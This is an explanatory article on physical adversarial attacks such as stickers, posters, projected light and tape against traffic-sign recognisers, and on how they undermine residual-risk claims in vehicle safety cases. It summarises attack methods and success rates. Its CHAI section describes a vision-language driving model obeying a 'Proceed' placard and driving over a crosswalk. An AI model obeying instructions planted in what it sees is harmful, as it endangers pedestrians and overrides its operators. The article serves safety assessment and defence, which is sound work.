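# Physical Adversarial Attacks and Residual Risk in Safety Cases for Learned Perception

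## What is a safety case, and what does it claim about the risk that remains?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries have long used safety cases, and companies that build automated vehicles now write them too. These vehicles rely on *learned perception*, which interprets camera or other sensor data with a model trained on examples. A person can make such a model miss or misread a road sign by putting specially chosen stickers on the sign or projecting a pattern onto it. Researchers call this a physical adversarial attack. A safety case ends in a claim about *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the maker has taken all protective measures. Physical adversarial attacks complicate that claim because an attacker can change the risk after the maker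 has estimated it.

### From camera image to reported sign

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) detects road signs and reports their type to the driver or to the driving software. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. A video camera sends frames to software that evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and shrinks each image, since a single high-definition frame holds over six million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each). An object detector then draws a *bounding box*, given by the coordinates of its corners, around each object and assigns the contents a label such as "car" or "stop sign". The results go into a database that tracks objects over time and combines the camera's detections with information from other sensors. A decision component reads the database and controls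 the brakes, accelerator and steering.

Engineers train a perception system on examples instead of writing a rule for recognizing a stop sign. They collect *n* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), each an image with its correct label, and assume that some unknown function *f* links the two, so that *y* = *f*(*x*). Training adjusts the parameters of another function, *h*, until its outputs are close to the labels. Engineers hope that *h* will also agree with *f* on images outside the collection.

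A reviewer can check ordinary software against its specification to find where they differ, but a learned recogniser is built from examples instead of a specification. Because *f* is unknown, no one can work out from a document which images *h* will fail on. Testing finds some of these images, but the range of scenes on an open road is far too large for testing to find them all.

The kinds of error are easier to list than the images that cause them. The detector may miss a stop sign, so the car enters the junction at speed. It may read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that a car on a motorway brakes for a sign meant only for exiting traffic. Or it may confuse one sign with another, such as 30 mph with 60 mph.

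### The parts of a safety case

One of the simplest notations for laying out a safety case is Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use in a set of templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. A *claim* is an assertion about a property of the system. *Evidence* is factual material, such as a test result, that supports a claim. An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support directly, so the people writing the case break it into sub-claims that are specific enough for evidence to support. A claim they assert without justification is an assumption. A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a claim or the argument that supports it.

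A small case for one driving task could run as follows.

- Top claim: the car stops at stop signs.
- Sub-claim A: the recogniser reports every stop sign on the car's path in time. Evidence: on test images that the developers never saw, it finds the sign in at least 95% of the frames from within 80 metres.
- Sub-claim B: once the recogniser has reported a stop sign, the car halts before the line. Evidence: braking tests on a wet track at the highest speed the system allows.
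- Argument: stopping at a sign takes noticing it and braking for it, and nothing more, so A and B together give the top claim.
- Defeater: the test images show only clean or naturally worn signs, so the 95% gives no information about a sign that someone has altered on purpose.

The words "and nothing more" are a side claim, Bloomfield and colleagues' term for a justification of the reasoning step itself. This side claim deserves as much scrutiny as the test results, because a recogniser that reports the sign but places it on the wrong road would satisfy A as worded, and the argument would still fail.

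Paterson and colleagues derive the figures in sub-claim A from the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, which could be set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on those miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so they then work out how many detections the decision component needs. Speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which the sign must be detected. Their example ends with three requirements: correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, a false stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and an estimated position within 1.2 metres of the true one.

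A detector that finds signs in 95% of frames can still miss some signs entirely. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 170 pictures in that time. If the missed 5% are scattered among those pictures, they hardly matter. But the detection rate would also be 95% if the detector found nineteen of twenty signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. Stickers stay on a sign from one frame to the next, so the misses they cause may well be concentrated on that sign.

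The defeater in the example is *undercutting* because it gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. A film of the car driving past an altered stop sign would be a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to believe that the claim is false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same method to advanced AI models, the team next gathers evidence about each defeater. It can drop a defeater that the evidence refutes, but must change the argument or the system if the evidence sustains the defeater. The case stays incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

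One reason to write defeaters down is to guard against wishful thinking. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, presents the search for defeaters as a way to combat confirmation bias. It also requires evidence to discriminate between the claim and its negation. Sub-claim A does badly on that test for altered signs, because a recogniser that any passer-by could fool with tape might score exactly the same on photographs of untouched signs as one that nobody could fool.

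### Risk, residual risk and who judges them

ISO 26262, the main international standard on failures of vehicle electronics, defines *safety* as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is weaker than the everyday sense of no danger at all (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). *Risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) cites the ISO definition of residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". A safety case therefore allows for some residual risk and claims that this risk is not unreasonable.

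To decide how much protection each hazard needs, ISO 26262 rates it by severity, exposure (how likely the situation is) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avert the harm). For the vehicle as a whole, a simple way to put a number on risk is to multiply probability by severity and add up over all situations *s* that the car may meet:

risk = Σ P(*s*) × P(harm | *s*) × severity(*s*)

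Here P(*s*) is how often the situation comes up and P(harm | *s*) is how likely the car is to hurt someone when it does. According to Koopman and Widen, car makers tend to examine hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends adding up the risks from all hazards and also counts damage to property, animals and the environment.

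*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* separates *microscopic* risk, which the system poses in a single scene, from *macroscopic* risk, the average risk it poses to society, measured for example by fatal accidents over a period. An altered sign can make the microscopic risk at one junction very high while barely changing a macroscopic measure such as the national accident rate.

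The maker is the first to judge what is acceptable, followed by public authorities. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it, and then have to show that the vehicle meets their definition. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the draft, which contained no numerical performance threshold. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. In the European Union they must approve a vehicle before it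 goes on sale. In the United States makers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety agency NHTSA can order a recall later.

The comparison with a competent human is demanding when signs have been altered, because most drivers can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks "absence of unreasonable risk" is too weak a definition of safety. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares it to calling food non-toxic, which is not enough to make it worth eating. He argues that in practice the phrase means a vehicle is not dangerous enough for a recall, which requires a specific fault that somebody can identify and fix. In his essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he explains that the most dangerous car on the road passes by that measure if its crashes show no particular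 pattern. So would a city full of robotaxis that drove like average 18-year-olds. He would keep the absence of unreasonable risk as one constraint among several. Others would be statistical harm no worse than that of comparable human drivers, no shift of risk onto an identifiable group such as pedestrians, and conformance to safety and security standards. He would consider a vehicle that fails any one constraint unacceptable, however well it does on the rest.

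The phrase "societal moral concepts" is arguably broad enough to cover all of this already. Koopman and Widen anticipate this objection and answer that a standard should spell out what it means, because companies that want to comply cheaply have every incentive to read a definition narrowly. Their complaint seems stronger as a criticism of how companies apply the definition than of its wording, and it matters for altered signs. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited has produced no pattern of crashes, so a manufacturer that thinks in terms of recalls has little reason to look for it. In Koopman and Widen's proposed definitions, whether a loss occurred does not depend on who is to blame, so an injury still counts when a vandal was at fault. Koopman's 2025 slides also list intentional abuse among the matters that a complete safety case has to address.

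### What an attacker adds

An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. A *physical perturbation* is a change made to an object or scene for the same purpose, such as a sticker, a poster or projected light. Unlike an edit to an image file, it has to work when seen through a camera from changing distances and angles.

An *attacker model* is the analyst's set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In a *white-box* attack the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its trained parameters, which a *black-box* attacker lacks. In a *transfer attack*, a black-box attacker computes the attack on a substitute model and then tries it on the real target. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. For example, if a maker blurs each image to wash out small stickers, an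 adaptive attacker looks for marks that still work after blurring.

An attacker chooses the worst input for the model, whereas the frequencies of rain and fog, P(*s*) in the sum above, depend on the climate and are unrelated to the model's weak points. A tester who samples enough ordinary driving will meet rain and fog about as often as customers do. Fog also varies along roughly a single scale. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a recogniser that meets its accuracy requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. If the fog in normal operation stays below that level, the maker can argue that the requirement holds.

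Their list of test conditions also includes damage to the sign (minor or severe) and obscuration (10% or 50%). These settings specify how much of the sign is damaged or hidden, but for an attacker the pattern matters at least as much as the amount. Suppose that one in a million ways of placing ten small stickers on a stop sign makes a certain recogniser miss it. A test on 1,000 signs with randomly placed stickers would have about one chance in a thousand of finding a failure, and teenagers who decorate signs for fun would almost never find a layout that works. An attacker who can search through layouts on a computer beforehand can find one that works and put it on a sign, where it will affect every passing car that uses that recogniser.

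## How can marks on a road sign make a recogniser miss or misread it?

An attacker with access to the model can calculate how to change an image, rather than trying the million sticker layouts in the example above one by one. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, so a computer can calculate how much each label's score would rise or fall if one pixel in the image became slightly redder or darker. This set of slopes is called the *gradient*. Training uses it to adjust the model's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image in many small steps until the output is wrong.

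In an image file, changes too faint for a person to notice are often enough to fool a recogniser. A roadside sign is harder to attack because the camera moves, the light changes, and sensor noise hides faint marks. The attacker also cannot alter the background, and a printer gets some colours wrong. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) accounted for these obstacles in their search for marks that would work. Most later printed attacks on signs build on their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2).

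### The objective behind a printed attack

RP2 looks for the change *δ* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖*M*·*δ*‖ + NPS(*M*·*δ*) + 𝔼ₓ[ *J*( *h*(*x* + *T*ₓ(*M*·*δ*)), *y*′ ) ]

- *δ* is the change in colour at each point of the sign. The computer adjusts only this.
- *M* is the *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying by it cancels every change outside the chosen patches, so the result fits on a few stickers. An attacker can give the mask the outline of graffiti, which most people ignore.
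- ‖*M*·*δ*‖ measures the size of the change, and the weight λ sets how much size counts. A large λ gives subtle marks, usually at some cost in success.
- NPS is the *non-printability score*. For each colour in the design, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the results. A colour that the printer can match exactly contributes zero.
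- *x* is a photograph of the sign, and 𝔼ₓ is the average over many such photographs from different distances and angles and in different light.
- *T*ₓ fits the change to each photograph, so that the sticker tilts and shrinks with the sign.
- *h* is the trained recogniser, *y*′ is the label that the attacker wants, and *J* is the *loss*, a number that is small when the recogniser reports *y*′ with confidence.

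The average in the last term lets an attack designed on a computer work on the road. Suppose one design gives the wrong label a score of 0.99 at 5 metres but 0.01 at 10 and 20 metres, while another gives it 0.7 at all three. A search using only the 5-metre photograph would pick the first design, but a search over the average picks the second, which keeps working as the car approaches.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) named this idea *expectation over transformation* in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They tested it by 3D-printing a toy turtle with a specially computed surface pattern and photographing it 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in two. They also designed a baseball to be classified as an espresso, and it was in 59 out of 100 photographs.

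Marks that work across a wider range of viewing conditions generally have to change the object more, so those that work along a whole approach to a junction tend to be easy to see. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their viewing conditions on a computer. Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation would miss some physical effects, so they combined it with real photographs of signs.

### The dispute over distance and angle

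In July 2017, when all this work first appeared, it was unclear whether such an average could exist for a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that month, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that it probably could not. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the images with three standard digital methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the new photographs. With one method, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances and would decide correctly most of the time.

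Their own results left room for doubt. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the clean prints, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One of their patterns, which was coarser because they had computed it against a sign classifier, became more effective with distance. The detector found 47% of those signs at 0.5 metres and only 7% at 1.5 metres. None of the three methods averaged over viewpoints.

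Eykholt and colleagues used RP2 to attack two *classifiers*, models that receive a picture of a single sign and name its type. One knew 17 American signs and was right on 91% of its test images. The other used German signs plus the American stop sign and was right on 95.7%. They photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also drove towards the signs at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone from about 250 feet (76 metres) and testing every tenth frame. A frame counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and had classified the clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

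A poster that covered the whole stop sign with a subtly altered copy made the first classifier output "Speed Limit 45" in every stationary photograph and every drive-by frame. Black and white stickers in the style of abstract art had the same effect in all the stationary photographs and 84.8% of the drive-by frames, though some of the margins were thin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the wrong label scored 0.37 and the runner-up 0.31. Stickers that spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE" worked in 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within 10 feet of the sign. Art stickers made the second classifier output "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

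The first classifier read the clean sign correctly in every drive-by frame but misread the altered one in most frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames, and at these rates the wrong label would win. A detection rate averaged over many signs can conceal this pattern.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) were unconvinced. In October, they reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that they had run two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A *detector* has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it, whereas the RP2 experimenters had cut the sign out of each frame by hand. According to Lu and colleagues, cropping tightly and then resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which was the point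 in dispute. The classifiers also used images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to corrupt. A detector draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and it can also use the sign's surroundings.

The cropping accounted for only part of the effect. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the art-sticker test with looser, partly random crops, the classifiers still gave the chosen wrong label in 70% and 60% of cases, and any wrong label in 90% and 100%. Both sides' results can be true, because the search that produced the stickers targeted classifiers and did not penalise designs that failed to fool a detector.

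Lu and colleagues had said only that nobody had yet fooled a detector, and two months later three of them did. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) minimised Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from a dozen videos, then printed three of the resulting patterns and fixed them to a real stop sign. All three patterns fooled the detector reliably when the researchers pasted them into video digitally. On the road, two worked only occasionally. The third, which disfigured the sign the most, did hide it from the detector, although the researchers suspected that a tree behind the sign had helped by reducing the contrast.

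Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted RP2 to a newer version of YOLO. This detector divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 1,805 in all, and it reports a stop sign if any box scores above a threshold. To hide the sign, the search has to push down the highest of all those scores, so they put that maximum in place of *J*. They also simulated the sign at many sizes and positions in the frame. The results were:

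| Attack and detector | Frames without a detected sign, indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster computed on YOLO v2, tried on Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The broad claim of July 2017 lasted about a year. Changing distance and angle only weakens attacks designed to withstand those changes, though it defeats others. The narrower claim, that success against a classifier proves little about whether an attack will work on a detector, has held up much better and still applies to some recent work.

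These tests went no farther than about 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres and to 60 degrees on either side. Their search disturbs the detector's intermediate calculations as well as its final scores, and it places the sign against backgrounds where it would plausibly stand. They reported success rates of up to 92.4%, and of over 60% and 78% against two detectors in various outdoor settings.

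For a safety case, the distances at which an attack is tested matter as much as its success rate. Paterson and colleagues' example required detection within 80 metres, and Zhao and colleagues use a braking distance of about 20 metres for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road. A sticker that hides a sign over the last 25 metres may take effect too late if the detector has already reported the sign at 60 metres. Among these early experiments, only the RP2 drive-by started from about the required distance, and it tested classifiers on hand-cropped images.

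### Hiding a sign, or making one appear

Zhao and colleagues distinguish *hiding attacks*, which make a system miss a real sign, from *appearing attacks*, which make it report a sign that is not there. RP2's original stop sign fits neither category because the classifier still reported a sign, but the wrong one.

Attacks with these two aims threaten different parts of the safety argument. A hidden stop sign contradicts the claim that the recogniser reports every stop sign on the car's path. A phantom stop sign or a phantom 5 km/h limit on a motorway may cause hard braking and a collision from behind. A phantom stop sign also conflicts with Paterson and colleagues' second requirement, that the recogniser report a false stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames.

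An appearing attack is also easier to place than a hiding attack. To hide a sign, an attacker has to reach that particular sign or shine light on it. The pattern for a phantom sign can go on a billboard, or on something that moves, such as a T-shirt or the back of a lorry. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues tried an early version with stickers that made a detector report stop signs where there were none, but they called their results preliminary. A pattern that works close up has fine detail that disappears at a distance, so Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another, one for long range and one for short range.

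The choice of material also affects how well an attack works. A poster lets the search alter the whole face of the sign, and outdoors it beat stickers by nine percentage points in the table above. Stickers are easier to pass off as vandalism, and projected light leaves nothing behind. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto and colleagues (2020) projected a computed pattern onto a stop sign so that detectors in passing cars would miss it. Instead of a printability score, their method needs a model of how the sign's surface looks under light of different colours. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports a success rate of over 77% from a moving vehicle on a private road.

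Other researchers have found more ways to use light. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In another, flickering LEDs exploited the fact that many cameras record an image row by row, so the camera recorded coloured stripes across the sign while people saw nothing unusual. Retroreflective patches look harmless by day and disrupt recognition only when headlights strike them at night, and electronic displays can show a false speed limit for as long as the attacker likes. An inspector checking signs in daylight would find no trace of most of these attacks, so a maker cannot assume that road maintenance will remove them.

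### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries either to make the marks look more innocent or to make them work better on a model that the attacker has never seen.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes TSEP-Attack, a method designed to make changes to a sign less noticeable. Stickers usually cover the numbers or arrows that drivers look at, so TSEP-Attack changes only a thin ring along the sign's edge, which covers less than 10% of the image on average. A neural network generates the pattern, and extra terms in the objective penalise colours and textures that differ from the surrounding sign. On 265 digital images of Chinese signs, the attack had full access to each of four classifiers, and its best success rates against them were 84.1%, 92.0%, 80.1% and 89.2%.

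Printing lowered these rates. Ji and colleagues photographed A4 prints with a phone at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack fooled the classifier they had computed it for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. It succeeded less often as the phone moved away. Any wrong label counted as a success, an easier goal than RP2's. They also cropped each photograph before classifying it, so the objection of October 2017 applies in full. Their experiment shows that altering only the rim of a sign can mislead a classifier, but it gives little information about whether the attack would work on a car that has to find the sign first.

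Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested a detector, over a longer range. Their appearing attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. The attacker asks for something like a stop sign with a ghost painted on it in place of the word. The search then adjusts the picture until a detector reports a stop sign, while a second term keeps it close to the ghost. Ma and colleagues printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, with a camera set up like those of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The detector saw the phantom sign in 83.3% of all frames:

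| Phantom sign | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

More importantly, the attack transfers between detectors. Ma and colleagues computed the stop-sign poster on one detector, but it also fooled six others in 64% to 100% of frames when viewed straight on in sunny weather. The weakest result was on YOLO v4, which detected the phantom in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. In a digital comparison across eight detectors, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for and at most 20.4% on any other, while DiffSign averaged 82.7%. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives its maker much less protection than the older attacks suggested.

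An experiment with different descriptions suggests a possible reason why the attack transfers between detectors. When the picture kept the shape and colour of a stop sign but lost the word, only 19% of people took it for a stop sign, while the detector did so 82% of the time. Without the octagonal shape, the detector's rate fell to 62%. People seem to rely on the word, while detectors seem to rely more on shape and colour, and several separately trained detectors may share that reliance. Ma and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the attack transfers so well.

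They also asked 121 people about the finished posters. About 21% thought the picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Most people did not think they might come across such a picture in daily life, but 41% did, compared with 12% and 14% for the pixel-based attacks.

An attack's effect on a simulated car depended on its range. DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did. The detector picked up one of those earlier attacks only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car. Ma and colleagues then tried their posters on two production cars.

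Another way to get transfer is to include several models in the search. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, minimise a weighted sum of losses

Σₘ αₘ *J*ₘ(*x*, *p*)

where *p* is the patch, *J*ₘ is the loss on detector *m*, and the weights αₘ shift during the search so that no single detector dominates. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one model does badly on the sum, so the search favours weaknesses that the models have in common. The patch is also *universal*, in the sense that one pattern has to work on whatever object carries it. RP2's stickers, by contrast, were made for one type of sign.

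They computed the patch using two detectors and tested whether it transferred to a third, SSD. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD scored 56.9 out of 100 for finding and labelling objects when each object carried a plain grey patch, and 32.1 when each carried the computed one. An older patch, made using a single detector, had already lowered the score to 37.5, so the gain from adding the second detector was real but modest, at about five points. The objects were people, vehicles and other general objects rather than road signs. The physical tests consist of example photographs without success rates, so they show that the printed patch can work but not how often.

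### Text that the model reads and obeys

Some newer driving systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes in both images and text and describes in words what it sees and what the car should do. Such a model can read any writing in view, so an attacker can put an instruction on a sign. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports on an attack of this kind from the University of California, Santa Cruz, called CHAI (Command Hijacking Against Embodied AI). A sign that said "Proceed" could direct the model to drive over a crosswalk with pedestrians on it.

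CHAI searches jointly over a sign's wording and its appearance, including font, colour, size and position, to make the model output the plan the attacker wants. With a generative model proposing the wording, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of simulated driving tests on DriveLM, a vision-language model for driving. Commands in three languages worked in one left-turn scenario. In a physical test, a small robotic car in a hallway followed the words "Proceed Onward", even though the model's output included a warning that the car might hit obstacles.

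In RP2 or DiffSign, the recogniser misidentifies the sign, reporting a stop sign as a speed limit or a ghost as a stop sign. Under CHAI, the model can read the sign perfectly but wrongly treats a stranger's placard as an instruction the car should obey. Better recognition would not fix this. A conventional recogniser with a fixed list of sign types would have no entry for "Proceed", so it would have no instruction to obey.

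The two are not completely separate, because a sign's appearance still matters. DriveLM ignored "Proceed" in black on neon green but followed it in yellow on a darker green, and the reason is not fully understood. Ismail quotes an industry source as saying that no production car relied on a vision-language model alone as of February 2026, and the supplier Mobileye told him that its own design was not at risk.

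A maker who does adopt such a model needs an additional claim in the safety case. In the small case for stop signs, the car might drive on because it followed an instruction on a piece of cardboard, even if the recogniser reported every genuine sign in time and the brakes worked flawlessly. The side claim that stopping takes noticing the sign and braking for it, "and nothing more", would then be false.

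## Do these attacks work on cars in production?

Some attacks work on production cars, but published attacks have failed on them far more often than on research models. One reason is that makers keep their recognisers secret, so attackers have to rely on transfer attacks, which are developed on a different model. Another is that a car tracks each sign over time instead of acting on single frames, and many recent cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it.

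### Tests on single cars, 2019 to 2021

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), who worked for the car-industry supplier Harman, describe the first successful attack on a commercial recogniser in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They had no access to the car's recogniser and expected fewer than 5% of their designs to fool it, so they screened the designs before printing any. They used their own classifier to alter speed-limit signs with grey marks that could pass for wear, and showed about 1,500 of the altered signs on a television screen. They photographed the screen from various angles at 7 to 15 metres and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled it in over 90% of the positions from which it read the clean sign correctly. The team chose a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove one car past them on a test track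 at 30 to 70 km/h.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The rate would be far lower for an arbitrary altered sign, because the printed designs had passed two rounds of selection. But an attacker needs only one design that works, and the television made it easy to look for one.

Sometimes the car showed no reaction to an altered sign. Morgulis and colleagues counted this as a failed attack, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. Under a safety case claiming that the recogniser reports every sign on the car's path, it would count as the car's failure. The researchers did count the attack as successful when the recogniser froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain.

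*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, reports that a two-inch strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85. The researchers first got this reading with four computed stickers, then tried fewer and simpler ones until they needed only the tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3. If the driver then engaged cruise control by double-tapping its lever, the car took 85 mph as its target speed and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that the cars sped up by the full 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the testers braked well before that.

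A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the tape would fool a person into reading 85 too. The objection has some merit, since the tape changes the shape of a digit instead of exploiting a quirk of the model. According to McAfee, though, many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. A competent driver would probably also doubt an 85 mph limit on a road that looks like a 35 mph road.

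McAfee's researchers tried the sign on a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera, which read it correctly in what they called very limited testing. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in the older hardware. A maker can therefore fix a weakness in its new models while thousands of older cars still have it, so a safety case has to state which cars it covers.

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes an experiment in which another Mobileye product, the 630 PRO, reported a false sign projected from a drone. By then, experiments had shown that individual products could be fooled, but nobody knew how common the weakness was.

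### Four car models and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large-scale test of these attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition systems. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they estimated represented at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023.

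The researchers tested two signs, the stop sign and the 25 mph limit. Not every car could read both, which left five sign-recognition functions to attack. They tried three published hiding attacks on each function: RP2, SIB (Zhao and colleagues' method, from the title *Seeing isn't Believing*) and the more recent FTE. They computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three runs at 5 mph, outdoors on sunny afternoons.

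Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The two were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, both against the stop-sign function of the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on research models.

No car in the test had a risk anywhere near 6.67%. On the vulnerable stop-sign function, two of the six attacks worked every time, and on the other four functions all 24 failed. Nor could an attacker have predicted which stickers to print, since RP2 worked only when computed on one substitute and SIB only when computed on the other. But six sets of stickers cost little, and anyone who can borrow the same model of car can try them all in an afternoon. (Whether a safety case should use the average or the worst case is a separate problem.)

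Most of the stickers in the study did not work, and the cars were ordinary consumer models, but the university's press release gives a more alarming impression. UC Irvine (2025) announced that stickers on road signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and mentioned Waymo's robotaxis to explain why the subject matters. Lead author Ningfei Wang said in the release, correctly, that an attacker would need little more than a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer.

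The conditions of the test limit what a maker can infer from the 28 failures:

- *Speed.* A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, and under three seconds at 25 mph. The slow approach gave the recogniser about five times as many frames in which to find the sign, so it probably made hiding harder than it would be in traffic.
- *Light.* All the runs took place in bright sun. Night driving could weaken printed patterns or, with other materials, make an attack possible that does nothing by day.
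- *Number of runs.* An attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.
- *Attacker.* The researchers used existing attacks and did not adjust them to the target cars.

The last of these matters most for a claim about an adaptive attacker. Morgulis and colleagues screened 1,500 designs to find a few good ones, and McAfee's team found its strip of tape by testing changes on the car itself. The 28 failures are decent evidence that published stickers, used unchanged, rarely work on these cars, but weak evidence about someone who owns the car and keeps trying.

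### Sign memory

In three of the four cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues found a feature they call *spatial memorization*. Once the recogniser has detected a sign, the system keeps the result until the car no longer needs it, usually when the car passes the sign's position. This helps in ordinary driving, for instance when a lorry blocks the camera's view of a stop sign it has already seen.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. In the simplest case, the recogniser gets *m* separate chances to detect a sign as the car approaches, and the attack works on each chance with probability *x*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work all *m* times, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once, so it fails only if it fails all *m* times. This gives

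hiding success = *x*ᵐ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Both attacks would score 50% on a test that counts single frames. To succeed half the time over five chances, a hiding attack must work about 87% of the time on each chance, and an appearing attack only about 13%.

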